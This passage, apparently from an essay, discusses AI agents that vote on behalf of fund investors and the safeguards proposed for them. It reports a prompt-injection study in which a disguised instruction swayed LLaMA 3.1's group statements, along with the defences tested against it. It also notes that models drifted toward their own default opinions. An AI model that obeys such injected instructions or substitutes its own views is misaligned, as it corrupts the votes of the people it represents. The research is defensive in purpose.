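In this invented example, the proposal has 61% support. But Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each estimate to a yes or no before adding them up. Amira would then count as a no and the other two as yeses, giving a 50–50 tie. The fund would also have to decide whether to split its shares in proportion to the total or cast them all for the winning side. These choices could matter as much as the representatives' accuracy.

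Investors' votes are weighted by how much they have invested, so accuracy should be reported as a share of the money invested as well as a share of the investors. An error about Amira moves the result two and a half times as far as the same error about Chloe. A fund's representatives could be 90% accurate by headcount and still get the result wrong if they misjudged its largest investors.

Fulay and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

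- The representative would tell investors how it voted and why, especially when the vote might surprise them.
- Investors could correct it, give it more context and update their views before important meetings.
- The fund would test predictions against real investors' votes on existing proposals and check whether they were equally accurate for different groups.
- Outsiders could audit the system, and investors could contest its decisions.
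- Investors could choose among different models, so that no single company controlled the votes.

The safeguards that depend on investors' attention may be the weakest. People who ignore a ballot will probably ignore a message about how their representative voted. Similarly, few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents. A fund could send fewer messages by asking investors only when their representative was unsure and the vote was close. Testing predictions against real votes seems more dependable because it needs only a sample of investors.

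The representatives might eventually predict how investors would vote if they had time to study a proposal. This could lead to better decisions, since most investors know little about most proposals. But nobody could check such a prediction against a real ballot, because the investors haven't studied the proposal. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, models moved towards their own default opinions when they judged voters' long-term interests. One partial check would be to let some investors study a proposal and compare their votes with the predictions.

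Delegation could also make investors pay even less attention. Fulay and colleagues reply that most small investors have almost no influence, so a representative could give them more say, and its explanations might lead some of them to take more interest. They recommend pilots that follow investors over time to see which effect is larger.

### Manipulating an AI vote

Someone who wants to influence a vote could try to manipulate the AI instead of persuading people. Gudiño-Rosero tested this on systems that write a joint statement from several people's opinions, using material from British discussion groups. Each test replaced one opinion with a disguised instruction, such as to argue that Scotland should leave the United Kingdom.

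With LLaMA 3.1, a small Meta model, a single instruction changed the statement's overall position in 57.9% of cases. Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. Attacks that favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties worked more often than those that favoured left-wing pro-independence parties.

Several defences together reduced the rate to 20.2%. One program removed suspicious opinions, another rewrote the rest in a fixed format, and extra training taught the model to count the opinions on each side before writing. The training made the largest difference. However, the defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

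Separate ballots should be safer than a joint statement. If each twin reads only its own user's information and ordinary software counts the votes, a false instruction from one user can corrupt only one ballot. But every twin has to read the proposal, so an instruction hidden there could reach all of them. Shareholder proposals often come from activists with a strong interest in the result. Organisers could check for hidden instructions by having a sample of twins vote on both the original text and a neutral summary, then investigating any large difference.
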